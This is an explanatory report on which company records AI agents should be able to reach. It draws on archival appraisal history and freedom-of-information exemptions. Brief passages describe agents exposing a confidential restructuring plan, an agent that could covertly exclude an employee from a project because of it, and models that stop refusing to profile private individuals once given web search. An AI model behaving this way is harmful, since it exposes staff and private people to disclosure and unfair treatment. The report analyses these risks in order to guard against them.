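# Which organisational knowledge should be kept out of AI agents' reach

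## What does it mean for knowledge to be within an AI agent's reach?

An AI agent is a language model that can search, read and act in an organisation's systems to carry out a task. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to their email, shared files and chat, so they have to decide which records an agent may use. A record is any document, message or data entry that an organisation holds. A record is within an agent's reach if the agent could retrieve it while working, even if it never does.

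*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) retells a fictional comic sketch from December 2026 in which an AI assistant uses a record that should have been out of its reach. Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of the technology advisory firm The Confluencial, acted both parts and posted the sketch on TikTok. An employee, Brenda, asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, to help her write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot draws on a file titled "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around the end of her job in February.

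The scenario predates the sketch. *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a December 2024 post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, asks readers to imagine a question about the organisation chart that brings up confidential material. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a November 2024 news report that customers had discovered Copilot could let staff read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. Michael Bargury told John that his company, Zenity, had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but the claim includes no figure, and Zenity sells tools for policing agents.

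### How an agent comes by its information

An agent usually works on its user's account. *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a 2026 Microsoft white paper, explains that when an employee connects ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to the company's Microsoft files, the tool receives an access token that identifies both the employee and the application. The tool sends this token with every request, and Microsoft's servers return whatever the employee is allowed to open. According to Microsoft, Copilot also shows users only data that they already have permission to view. A coding agent on a laptop has even fewer limits. "It runs as you," writes Heaton (2026) in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, so it can open every file and contact every server that the programmer can.

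Within those limits the agent has to find things. Bhatt and colleagues set out the steps for an email assistant:

1. Before anyone asks for anything, the system builds an index. It turns each subject line, message and attachment in the mailbox into a list of numbers (an embedding), such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The user makes a request, for example for a draft reply to Bob, and the system turns the request into numbers in the same way.
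3. The system compares the request with the index and picks the closest items, up to a fixed number.
4. It places passages from those items in front of the request, and the model writes its text from the whole.
5. The agent shows the user a draft to approve or, in what Bhatt and colleagues call the fully agentic mode, sends the message itself.

Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The comparison in step 3 measures similarity of meaning, not whether a passage is confidential or whether the user expected to see it, so a request about first-quarter goals could plausibly turn up a plan for first-quarter dismissals. An employee using an ordinary search box has to suspect that a file exists before looking for it, but Brenda had no such suspicion.

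The index can cover many kinds of information. According to Microsoft, Copilot's sources include documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts, and organisations can add data from other systems, along with lists of who may see each item. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that Copilot and agents cite SharePoint, its platform for shared files, more than any other source.

Borrowed permissions can go out of date. Some connectors query Microsoft's servers each time, while others copy files into the AI vendor's own store and search the copy. With the second kind, an employee who lost access to a file on Monday may keep getting answers from it until the next synchronisation. Microsoft warns of this delay in its white paper, and notes that the synchronising connectors for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply the permissions as they stood at the last copy. Microsoft was comparing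 rivals with its own product, but any connector that searches a copy has this weakness.

Fine-tuning a model on an organisation's documents, which means continuing its training on them, can remove their access restrictions, because what the model learns carries no access list. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an employee outside HR who is not allowed to open the company's pay policies. A model fine-tuned on those policies may still reveal their substance to him in paraphrase during ordinary use. The researchers propose that a user should have access to the model only if that user may open every document in its training set. To build a model for a particular group, the organisation would therefore use only documents that everyone in the group may open. A model for the whole company could be trained only on what the whole company can already read, which may exclude much of what would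 have made it useful.

### Why the user's permissions do not settle the matter

The rule that an agent sees only what its user may see works less well than it could, because permissions often don't match what the organisation intended. Microsoft calls this gap internal oversharing, meaning that employees have access to more than their roles require. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most of it to configuration, such as sites open to everyone in the organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the surrounding site. The rest comes from habit. Microsoft has observed that people upload files without checking who can open the folder, and that some would rather share with a large group than pick out individuals. Many colleagues can then open a file they don't know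 exists.

In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, a saleswoman whose customers are pressing her for news asks Copilot about the 2025 product plans. Copilot returns several plainly sensitive documents that she should not be able to open, because the permission checks worked correctly on permissions that had been set wrong.

*Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article in the trade publication Petri, argues that critics are wrong to blame Copilot, because it reflects whatever security an organisation already has. It says the real failure is years of careless data management. In its example, a finance analyst could always have opened a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses but never looked for it, and now sees its contents in a Copilot reply. The article is right about where the fault lies, but it doesn't explain why the fault did so little harm for so long.

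The spreadsheet had stayed private because searching for it took effort. American lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity, a phrase the government used in the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI, under the Freedom of Information Act, for its summary of one private citizen's criminal history. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in the summary because arrests and convictions are public events. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that someone might gather by a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in a single place. The Court reasoned that a compilation can harm a person's privacy more than all its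 pieces do separately.

The ruling interprets one exemption (a legal ground for withholding information) in one statute, and it does not govern how a company searches its own files. The justices also accepted that in many contexts the difficulty of obtaining information is no reason to exempt it from release. Being hard to find may explain why a record stayed private without showing that it should have.

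The Court's point about cost does apply to agents. The FBI had spent public money preparing and indexing summaries on more than 24 million people, and the justices took that spending as proof that the facts were not otherwise freely available. An agent can assemble a summary when somebody asks, so none has to be prepared in advance. According to John, Bargury argues similarly that the builders of office systems assumed enough friction would put off curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". *Governance in the age of AI*, a guide from Microsoft's own IT department, likewise advises customers that security through obscurity no longer works, because Copilot can search everything an organisation holds almost at once.

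Bargury sells monitoring and Microsoft sells clean-up tools alongside Copilot, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. Other evidence comes from *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which tested how much AI systems can gather about individuals from the open web. Without web search the models found little; DeepSeek V3 turned up an average of 2.9 web addresses and facts. With search they found more, and most models stopped refusing such requests entirely. The profiling took so little time and money that private individuals could do it. The experiments did not cover office systems, but an office agent has an easier job in one respect because it already has access to the files.

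### Two ways to be wrong

A record is sensitive for a given audience if letting that audience see it would do harm. The HR director who wrote the restructuring plan can read it without harm, but Brenda cannot, so a single label on the file cannot be right for both of them.

Anyone who sorts records for an agent can therefore wrongly release a sensitive record or wrongly withhold a harmless one that the agent could have used. Wrong releases make the news, but a wrong withholding usually goes unnoticed, because the agent just gives a less complete answer and the user cannot tell what is missing.

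American law was slow to give people recourse against the second mistake. As the Supreme Court's opinion recounts, the public records provision that Congress passed in 1946 had no remedy for wrongful withholding. Under the Freedom of Information Act, which replaced it, a court can order an agency to hand over records, and the agency has to justify its refusal. An employee whose AI agent cannot see a harmless file has nobody comparable to appeal to, and will seldom know that the file was withheld.

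Organisations seem to withhold a great deal of knowledge from AI. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The software vendor CoreView, which stands to gain from such fears, produced the research, and the figure doesn't separate prudent delays from needless ones. Still, an organisation that cancels the whole deployment withholds harmless information along with confidential data.

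Smaller measures have the same effect on a smaller scale. Minasyan describes a setting that blocks Copilot and agents from an entire SharePoint site, regardless of who may open its files, and suggests it as a temporary step while administrators sort the files one by one. Until they finish, every harmless file on that site is wrongly withheld. Microsoft recommends starting with a pilot that limits Copilot to at most 100 popular, low-risk sites, which also withholds harmless files. Both measures may be sensible, but their drawbacks grow the longer the sorting takes.

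### Reading, repeating and acting

Someone who says an agent should not "have" a record may want to stop the agent from reading it, repeating it to the wrong person, or acting on it.

An agent reads a record when the system retrieves it and its text enters the model's input. For some records, this alone does harm. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the text leaves the organisation's systems, and the vendor may store or process it under its own rules. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, also lists the agent's queries, its intermediate results, the memory it writes and the messages it exchanges with other agents as places where sensitive information can escape. An answer that contains no sensitive information is therefore weak evidence that none got out.

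In the sketch, the agent repeats information to the user. It may equally repeat it to someone the user writes to, and then borrowed permissions can fail even when all of them are correct. Suppose Alice may open a file and Bob may not. Alice asks the agent to answer Bob's email, the agent searches with Alice's permissions, and the file's contents end up in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the system should check the permissions of everyone who will receive the text, including people in copy. If any of them may not see a passage, the system should leave it out or, where Alice reviews the draft, ask her first. This check would protect Alice's file, but it relies on access lists, which they acknowledge can be wrong. It would not help Brenda's employer, whose mistake was in the list.

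Acting means that the agent sends, changes, books or deletes something because of what it has read. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, rates a bad action based on out-of-date material as a higher risk than a bad answer. A person can look at an answer before anything follows from it. An agent can also do harm without disclosing anything. If it had read the restructuring plan and was then asked to staff a spring project, it might leave Brenda off the team without mentioning dismissals to anyone. A record can be dangerous to act on even if it isn't sensitive, such as a price list that has since changed. Some actions also damage the records themselves, and in November 2026 Microsoft announced ways to recover when an agent deletes content by accident.

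For these reasons, *CAGE-1* treats the user's access and the agent's access separately. The system has to know what the user may do, how much of that authority the user has delegated, what the agent itself may do, and which actions must go to a person first. Putting a record out of the agent's reach prevents the agent from reading it, repeating it or acting on it, but also rules out every legitimate use the agent could make of it. If an organisation lets the agent read the record and tries to stop it from repeating or acting on the contents, it keeps those uses but relies on the agent's discretion or on technical controls that may fail.

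Archivists and the officials who review classified government files have been deciding what a given audience may see since long before AI agents existed. There are too few of them for the pages they must review, and they too can err by opening a record or by keeping it closed. They have also debated the principles and measured the costs and mistakes, so their experience provides evidence that workplace agents are still too new to supply.

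## How have archivists decided what to keep and what to open?

Archivists first judge whether a record is worth keeping, and for how long, which they call appraisal. Later, somebody judges whether outsiders may read it. Most of the theory concerns appraisal, because twentieth-century governments produced more paper than anyone could store or read, and archivists disagreed about who should decide what to discard. Fixed waiting periods mostly determined when records were opened, until those periods became short.

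### Who should choose?

Hilary Jenkinson spent his career at Britain's Public Record Office, the national archive, and ran it from 1947 to 1954. He published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when the First World War had left behind, by one estimate, as many records as the office already held. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) points out that, contrary to a common view, Jenkinson was aware of this mass of records but still held that archivists should not choose which records to keep.

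Jenkinson believed that official papers were impartial evidence because officials wrote and filed them to get their business done, with no thought of historians. An archivist who picked out the important ones would add personal judgement to the collection, and could not know what future historians would want. Jenkinson also distrusted historians as advisers, since they would favour the records that suited their own research. He therefore left destruction to the officials who had made the records, on condition that they thought only of their practical needs and not of posterity. Under his "Golden Rule", they were to keep their papers complete and orderly enough that, if the whole staff vanished, a successor could carry on the work.

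But officials may have bad reasons for destroying records. The Canadian archivist Cook (1999) warned that Jenkinson's approach, at its most extreme, would let administrative whim or state ideology distort the archive, as happened in the Soviet Union. Even Jenkinson's admirers disagreed with him here, and the leading archivists of Canada and Australia set out the difficulties in a volume published in his honour.

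Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, gave archivists the job of choosing what to keep, which Jenkinson had refused them. Between 1930 and 1952 the American federal government created seven times as many records as in all its earlier history. Schellenberg (1956) argued that no government could afford to keep them all, and that careful destruction helped research because scholars could not find their way through so many. He separated a record's primary value, its use to the agency that made it, from its secondary value, its use to everybody else. Archives exist for the secondary value, which he divided into two kinds. A record has evidential value if it shows how an agency was organised and what it did, and informational value if it contains information about the people, places or events that the agency dealt with.

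Schellenberg proposed judging the informational value of records by their uniqueness, form and importance. An archivist first asks whether the same information is as complete and usable elsewhere, whether the archive would be keeping duplicates, and how much information the records hold for the space they take up. The archivist then asks how much the information matters and to whom. Schellenberg put importance last because an archivist can check the facts behind the other tests, whereas importance is "the realm of the imponderable". In the case of the census, published statistics already contain most of what a scholar needs, yet the National Archives kept the original household schedules from 1790 to 1880, partly because some migrations can be traced only through people's names.

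Schellenberg did not think the tests could ever become exact rules. He even saw an advantage in inconsistency, because two archives that judge differently may between them save what either alone would have thrown away. To appraise 65,000 cubic feet of old accounting records, the National Archives used its own specialists and then brought in outside experts on military history, western history and public administration. The National Archives (2007) took a similar view half a century later, telling its staff that appraisal "is not a rote exercise".

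Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous", and later critics objected that his method relied on guessing what researchers would want. The American archivist Gerald Ham complained in 1975 that archivists who followed research interests became weathervanes, turning with each new fashion among historians. In Germany, Hans Booms said that the job required clairvoyance.

Giving archivists the decision did not make them independent of the officials either. In 1945 and 1946 American archivists approved requests from the FBI to destroy some of its files, relying on the bureau's descriptions of them. Historians, journalists and campaign groups sued in 1979 to stop the destruction. The archivist in charge of the Justice Department's records told the court that he had used earlier decisions, Schellenberg's bulletin, reference material about the FBI and his own experience. A colleague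 testified that the appraisal process "actually begins in the agency". So Schellenberg's method could depend on the same people as Jenkinson's, even though archivists approved the decisions.

### Grigg's easier question

In Britain, cost forced the government to reconsider which records to keep. *‘The dreadful flood of documents’* (Rock, 2016) describes how Winston Churchill, on learning in late 1951 that new filing cabinets for government offices would cost £300,000 in a single year, suggested that officials pay more attention to destroying old papers. The Treasury was already planning an inquiry. The Committee on Departmental Records (1954), known as the Grigg committee after its chairman, Sir James Grigg, found that the Ministry of Supply alone filled 12 miles of shelving a year. The existing rules required someone to check almost every paper for possible historical or legal importance,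 a task so large that departments gave it to junior staff, who lacked the experience to judge.

The committee wanted officials to judge whether their department was likely to need a paper again, instead of having clerks guess whether historians would want it in 50 years. It believed either test would lead to nearly the same papers being kept if the officials decided soon after a file went out of use and counted future precedents as needs. Meat rationing was due to end in 1954, for instance, but the main papers on it would survive because the government might one day have to ration meat again.

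Two reviews at fixed intervals followed from this:

1. At the First Review, no more than five years after a file passes out of active use, a senior records officer decides whether the department still needs it. The officer works with whole files, judged from their titles where possible, and not with single papers. Departments estimated that between 50 and 90 per cent of their papers could go at this point.
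2. At the Second Review, when the file is 25 years old, the records officer and someone from the Public Record Office ask directly about its historical importance. They have far fewer files to consider by then, and can see more clearly what came of them.

Some large sets of similar papers, such as benefit claims and tax returns, went through a separate procedure because each paper means little alone but a sample can show a social trend. Parliament passed a new Public Records Act in 1958. *A Guide for Departmental Record Officers*, a government manual revised several times, set out how departments should handle their records under the Act.

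The main evidence against the scheme comes from Rock, one of three official historians of British criminal justice, who found that many of the files they went looking for were gone. He concludes that the reform was driven mainly by the wish to save money, labour and space, and that much of scholarly interest was lost as a result. The committee had acknowledged that there would be losses, but argued that any other workable system would lose more. That claim is very hard to test, because nobody can now read the destroyed files or know what clerks would have thrown away under the old rules. Still, the committee had only assumed that a department's needs would match a historian's interests, and the missing files are evidence that they often didn't.

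### Judging the office before the file

Cook wanted archivists to choose records without predicting what researchers would want and without handing the decision back to officials. In his method, macroappraisal, archivists first study what an institution is for, which offices carry out its main functions, how those offices reach decisions, and what records the process leaves behind. They decide which functions matter most to society before they look at the records those functions produced. Cook also asked them to pay attention to where citizens deal with the institution, since people on the margins of society may leave few other traces.

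The idea had German forerunners. Schellenberg reports in his National Archives bulletin that H. Meinert wanted archivists to consider an office's position in the government structure, its activities, and its relation to the offices above and below it. Meinert thought that records could not be reviewed in isolation.

Macroappraisal saves a great deal of reading, because a few studies of functions can decide whether thousands of boxes are kept. Its critics doubt that it avoids the old problem. Tschan quotes the archival theorist Luciana Duranti, who argued that any judgement of value is about content, and that macroappraisers assume "good provenance equals good content". (Provenance means who made a record and in the course of what work.) Terry Eastwood, another theorist, asked what an office's importance was relative to. Tschan sides with them and regards the method as Schellenberg's values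 with "society" substituted for historical research. That seems a little harsh, because it is easier to find out what an office does than what a historian will want in 2080. But the objection about content is sound, since important offices also produce a lot of dull paper and minor offices occasionally file something that matters.

By 2005, archives had many collections that they had chosen to keep but that readers could not use, because staff had not finished sorting and describing them. In *More Product, Less Process* (2005), the American archivists Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner blamed the profession's habits. Staff were removing staples and paper clips, replacing folders and putting single items in order, whether or not the collection deserved it. Greene and Meissner urged archivists to do the least work that would let a reader use a collection, and to do more only for collections that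 merited it. They reasoned that leaving a collection closed to every reader was worse than opening it untidy.

The main objection to this lighter approach is that it can miss sensitive records. An archivist who goes through a collection sheet by sheet would find the medical letter in the middle of the committee minutes. Without that check, the archive may open the letter before anyone on its staff has seen it. Archivists who favour the lighter approach reply that staff can check more closely the parts of a collection where such records are likely, such as personnel or legal files. The reply has merit, but like macroappraisal it relies on judging what records contain without reading them.

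### Opening is a question about harm

Archivists use these appraisal methods to judge what a record is worth, but whether to open it depends on the harm it could do. A record can be both valuable and sensitive. Census schedules are both because they name people, so the United States keeps each census closed for 72 years and Britain for 100.

Archivists have long decided separately what to keep and what to open. Schellenberg's 1956 manual, *Modern Archives*, has separate chapters on appraisal standards and access policies. Pinkett's *Accessioning Public Records* quotes a 1977 American commission that wanted government information made public "as soon as feasible", subject to national security and constitutional rights. The commission treated harm as a reason to delay opening a record, but still wanted the record preserved. If the two decisions are merged, officials might destroy a file just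 because it is embarrassing, or an archive might open one just because it is interesting.

The Committee on Departmental Records dealt with access separately and based it on the age of the records. Records worth keeping would go to the Public Record Office at 25 years, and the public could read them at 50. The committee admitted that some classes of record could safely open sooner. It chose one long period for all of them partly because officials would write less frankly if they expected the public to read their words within their lifetime. It also wanted to protect the convention that ministers take collective responsibility for Cabinet decisions. Records would open automatically at 50 years unless a department gave notice that it wanted to hold a class of them back for longer, and the Public Record Office could object.

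Another argument the committee heard shows where sensitivity review, which means checking records for content that would do harm if a given audience saw it, came from. Witnesses pointed out that if ordinary files opened before 50 years had passed, someone would have to search them for copies of Cabinet papers and extracts from Cabinet minutes. The committee thought this manageable, since staff had to go through the files before transfer anyway. But the witnesses had identified two lasting difficulties. Secret information gets copied into other files, and the sooner an archive opens its records, the more of them someone has to read first.

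British law then shortened the time before records opened. The 1958 Act adopted the 50-year period, with an exception for information that the public had supplied in confidence, where opening it would be a breach of good faith. Parliament cut the period to 30 years in 1967. From 2005 the Freedom of Information Act gave everyone the right to request a record of any age, and the government had to justify each refusal by a specific exemption. Records now reached the archive while many of the people named in them were alive and some of the disputes were unfinished, so a fixed closure period was no longer enough to protect those people. Departments had to read the records they had selected and, where an exemption applied, close the whole file or black out a passage.

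### How time limits work

A time limit on keeping a record closed is a prediction that the harm from opening it will have faded by a certain date. Its great advantage is that nobody has to read the record to decide whether to open it. It also means that the record opens unless someone objects, rather than staying closed until someone acts to open it.

Britain's current limit is 20 years. Parliament reduced it from 30 in 2010, and the government phased in the change over ten years from 2013. A department must transfer a record to the National Archives or destroy it by the time it is 20 years old, unless it gets permission to keep it. Some exemptions from disclosure also lapse with age. The exemption for the making of government policy lasts 20 years, and the one for law enforcement lasts 100.

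A record that is still sensitive when it reaches the archive gets a closure period, after which it opens or someone reviews it again. Archivists set the length by estimating when opening the record would stop being harmful. For personal information, British practice has been to assume that people live to 100. If a file concerns an adult of unknown age, the archivist assumes that the person was 16 when the record was made and closes the file for 84 years. This crude rule will keep many harmless files closed for decades after the person has died, but anyone can apply it quickly and without research.

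The United States sets a deadline for declassifying records. President Clinton introduced it in 1995, and President Obama kept it in Executive Order 13526 of 2009. Under that order, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt specific information that falls within one of nine categories, such as the identity of a secret source. Most exempted records then have a second deadline at 50 years, and a few remain classified until 75 or beyond. Declassified records may still be closed to the public under other restrictions, including those protecting personal privacy.

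The exemptions partly defeat the deadline's purpose. An agency that wants to keep a secret past the deadline has to find it first, so its staff read through the records as the date approaches. The deadline still gives this work an end date, and records lose their secrecy if the agency does nothing. But it saves reading only if the agency is willing to leave some records unread.

### What carries over to AI agents

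Macroappraisal applies most directly to agents. An organisation cannot read every file before connecting an agent, but it knows what its teams do. Without reading any files, it could block the agent's access to those of a human resources team that plans dismissals and allow access to the building managers' files. Duranti's objection also applies, because the human resources team produces the holiday calendar, which would be wrongly withheld, and the building managers may have a list of desks to clear by February, which would be wrongly released. The Grigg committee's witnesses would have recognised the second problem, because a block on the restructuring plan doesn't cover a paragraph that someone pasted from it into an email.

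The Grigg committee's change of question is also worth copying. Judging whether a file could ever hurt anyone is as hard for an office manager as judging historical importance was for a junior clerk, but the manager can say who needs the file for their work. An organisation that substitutes the second question for the first should check that the answers agree, which the committee did only by argument. The committee did insist on spot checks, having found senior officers who had little idea what their reviewing staff were doing. Excessive destruction would also come to light without checks, because sooner or later an official would ask for a file and find it gone. Agents give no such warning, so someone has to look for files that were wrongly withheld.

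Wrongly withholding a file from an agent is much easier to correct than an archivist's decision to destroy one. Rock found that files on criminal justice were gone, and they could not be recovered. A file that an agent cannot open still exists, and an administrator can restore access in minutes. It is therefore reasonable to withhold when in doubt, provided that someone reviews the decision after a few months, because an organisation may be unable to undo a wrong release.

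Restrictions that expire suit agents well, but they should be shorter than the ones archivists use. Historians can wait 20 years because a record keeps much of its research value while the harm from opening it fades. Most records that an agent uses are useful now, and next year's staff will want newer versions. Restrictions on agents should end after an event rather than on a fixed date. For example, a restructuring plan is most dangerous before the company announces it, so its restriction could end on the day of the announcement. American classification rules already allow this, since the official who classifies a document can name an event after which it is no longer secret. Automatic expiry would be wrong for records that stay sensitive, such as a colleague's medical history, which could do as much harm after a project closes as before.

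Once a public archive opens a record, anybody may read it for any purpose, so the reviewer has to imagine every possible reader. That is why Schellenberg found importance so hard to judge, and why closure periods are so long. Organisations mostly do not have this difficulty, because they know which employee is asking and often what the task is. An organisation can let an agent read salaries to prepare the payroll but not to draft a newsletter. If it opened only records that were safe for everyone for ever, as an archive must, it would withhold far more than necessary. The value of a record is also easier to judge, because an agent mostly needs what Schellenberg called primary value. Jenkinson's Golden Rule describes this need quite exactly, since the agent, like a newcomer, has to carry on the work from the papers alone.

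The Grigg committee feared that officials would stop writing frankly if strangers could read their words within their lifetime, so it gave them 50 years of protection. This worry applies more strongly to agents than to archives, because an agent can quote someone's email to a colleague the afternoon it is sent. If the committee was right about how people behave, staff who know this will write less down, and the organisation will lose knowledge that no access rule can recover.

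## Which kinds of organisational knowledge are there reasons to withhold?

Freedom of information laws are a good starting point for a catalogue, because their exemptions already divide sensitive records into kinds. At least ninety countries have such laws, according to *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019). Moss and Gollins (2017), in *Our Digital Legacy*, an essay on digital archives, count some 24 exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 27 protects relations with other countries, section 35 the making of government policy, and section 40 personal information. *Key Questions for Public Authorities*, a working document of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, also lists health and safety, information provided in confidence, legal advice and commercial interests. The American Act has nine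 exemptions, and the Department of Justice guide to them has chapters on trade secrets, personnel and medical files, and confidential sources.

These laws concern what the public may see, whereas an agent usually works for someone inside the organisation, but harms similar to most of these can arise there too. Few companies conduct diplomacy, but their staff write candid remarks about customers, suppliers and regulators. Such remarks can also become more sensitive with time. McDonald and colleagues give the example of Brexit, which may have made officials' earlier comments about European countries more damaging. Staff jokes about a competitor might likewise matter little until the company decides to buy it.

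Belonging to one of these classes is not enough reason to withhold a record. Section 35 is a class-based exemption, so it covers any paper that relates to policy-making, sensitive or not. But under the ICO's *Section 35* guidance, a department must still weigh the public interest for and against release, based on what the particular paper contains. The US Congress added a similar check in 2016. As a federal appeals court explained in *David Rudometkin v. United States* (2025), an agency must release even exempt information unless it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm" an interest that the exemption protects, or another law forbids the release. An organisation that blocks its agent from everything marked "HR" is withholding records by class without considering whether disclosure would cause harm.

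Avoiding embarrassment should not count as a reason for secrecy. American officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment to a person or an agency. A manager who keeps the report on a failed project from an agent because it looks bad is no more justified, and deprives colleagues planning a similar project of a useful warning.

### Unfinished decisions

The American Exemption 5 covers several kinds of internal paper, among them deliberative material, which means records of how officials reached a decision. Courts apply two tests, and a record must pass both. The Department of Justice guide defines them as follows:

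- The record must be predecisional: someone produced it before the agency adopted the policy in question.
- The record must be deliberative: it played a direct part in reaching the decision, by making recommendations or expressing opinions on legal or policy matters.

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) uses papers from the Clinton White House to test whether a language model can spot deliberative sentences. One sentence suggests announcing that AmeriCorps, the national service programme, will expand to include a child-care corps. It is deliberative because it recommends something that nobody has yet decided. Another reports a finding that up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly, so it is not deliberative, although it may sit in the same memo.

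American courts give three purposes for protecting an agency's deliberations: to encourage frank discussion between subordinates and superiors, to prevent the early release of policies the agency has not adopted, and to avoid confusing the public with reasons that were not the grounds for the decision. An appeals court allowed the Food and Drug Administration to withhold how far its proposals had moved up the chain of approval, because officials who had to "punch a public time clock" might decide in haste. An agent could reveal the same kind of information by answering a question about who is reviewing a reorganisation proposal.

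Confusion about reasons is probably a bigger danger with agents than with people. Someone who opens an old memo can see its folder, its date and perhaps a colleague's objection in the margin. An agent may receive only the passage that best matches its query, and then attribute to the company a reason that the board rejected.

It can be hard to tell whether an organisation has finished deciding. The Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* (2021) describes one such dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. In 2013 two wildlife agencies drafted opinions that the rule would jeopardise protected species, but their decision-makers did not approve the drafts or send them to the EPA. After the EPA changed the rule, the agencies issued a final opinion concluding that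 it would not jeopardise protected species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the 2013 drafts, arguing that they were the agencies' final view of the 2013 proposal.

The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the agencies could withhold the drafts. The majority reasoned that a document is final when it communicates a policy on which the agency has settled, and that these drafts came last only because they "died on the vine". The label "draft" is evidence that a document may change, but not proof. The two dissenting justices thought that a draft opinion of this kind would normally be final, because it leaves the EPA almost the same choices as the finished version. They wanted a lower court to decide whether the 2013 papers had reached that stage.

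In Britain, the ICO says that a public announcement usually marks the end of policy formulation, and that statistics officials used as background lose the protection of section 35 once ministers have decided. It rejects the idea that policy is a "seamless web" of constant review, because policy normally develops in stages that begin and end. A company would do well to take the same view of its strategy, because an executive who says it is always under review could withhold every strategy paper for ever. In the United States, agencies have been unable since 2016 to use the deliberative process privilege to withhold records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

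The case for privacy is strongest while a decision is still being made. In *ICO Delays And Section 35 Of The Freedom Of Information Act 2000*, the law firm Nelsons quotes an Information Commissioner's decision on material that the Ministry of Justice was still using to prepare policy proposals. The Commissioner believed that releasing the material could affect those proposals and undermine the "safe space" that officials need.

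The Grigg committee feared that officials would write less frankly, but the ICO's guidance refers to later cases in which British tribunals were sceptical of claims that disclosure has this chilling effect. Those cases concern occasional releases to the public, often long after the event, so they are only weak evidence about how staff will write once agents can read their messages.

Section 35 also raises the question of how much of a document to withhold. In a case about a school funding crisis, the Commissioner had exempted a single bullet point from a set of minutes. The Information Tribunal exempted all the minutes, because the discussion as a whole concerned the making of policy. Where a paper mentions policy-making only in passing, the exemption covers just that mention. Agents retrieve passages, so an organisation could in principle withhold the recommendation in a memo and leave the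 findings within reach, but a person or program would have to tell them apart.

### What companies hold

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of office agents, divides the sensitive records of imaginary companies into nine types: legal and compliance records, technical and security material, financial records, drafts, HR files, executive strategy, customer data, unprofessional chat between colleagues, and personal matters unrelated to work. Legal records made up 22.4 per cent of the sensitive entries, HR files 15.6 per cent and financial records 13.8 per cent. A language model generated most of the scenarios, so these shares don't show how common each type is in real companies.

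The types help someone find sensitive records, but a decision about an agent also depends on who would suffer, for how long, and whether the harm begins when the agent reads the record. For the main kinds, the answers are roughly these:

| Kind of record | Who is harmed | When the harm fades | Can reading alone do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and health data | The person described | An address within years; a diagnosis perhaps never | Yes, if the agent's task does not fit the purpose of the data |
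| Personnel investigations | Complainant, accused and witnesses | Partly when the case closes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Whistleblowers' names | The whistleblower | Rarely while those involved still work in the field | Yes, if the law limits who may know |
| Privileged legal advice | The organisation, in a dispute | When nobody can sue over the matter any more | Possibly, if an outside company runs the agent |
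| Trade secrets | The organisation | When rivals discover the secret or stop wanting it | Possibly, by weakening the legal claim |
| Passwords and security plans | The organisation and everyone whose data it holds | When someone changes the password or replaces the system | Yes, because the agent can use them |
| Negotiating limits | The organisation | After signature, though they matter again at renewal | No, unless the agent deals with the other side |
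| Material behind information barriers | Clients and investors | When the deal becomes public | Yes, if the agent also serves people across the barrier |
| Unfinished decisions | Staff, and the quality of the decision | When the organisation announces its choice | Rarely |
| Superseded policies | Whoever relies on them | It grows as the rules move on | Yes, if the agent acts on them |

Gollins, McDonald and colleagues found in *On Using Information Retrieval for the Selection and Sensitivity Review* that personal information is the largest category of sensitive information by volume in many British government departments. They add that other kinds, such as material that could damage national security, often carry more risk. A company that allocates its effort by number of files may therefore spend most of it on low-risk details such as phone numbers. The risk also varies widely within personal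 information. In Britain, the name of an informant in a war zone can stay closed for up to 120 years, because exposure could endanger the informant or their family.

Withholding files on misconduct can do harm. Moss and Gollins point out that inquiries into the abuse of children, and into the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, depended on finding records about individuals. The police gave the official version of events at Hillsborough, and evidence from other people contradicted it. An HR investigator looking into a complaint about a manager needs to know about earlier complaints, and an agent that cannot find them may report that the manager has a clean record. The investigator's agent should have access to these files, but almost nobody else's should.

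A negotiating limit is a good example of a record that does harm only when it reaches the wrong reader. A buyer who will pay at most £2 million for a supplier's machines wants the agent to know this when it compares offers, but the figure becomes a risk when the same agent drafts the email to the supplier. Fu and colleagues mention disclosing a walk-away price during a negotiation as a typical failure of the models they tested. The organisation could give the limit to an agent that only analyses offers and keep it from the one that writes to suppliers.

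### When the law counts reading

For several rows of the table, the law attaches consequences to access itself, even if the agent never repeats a word.

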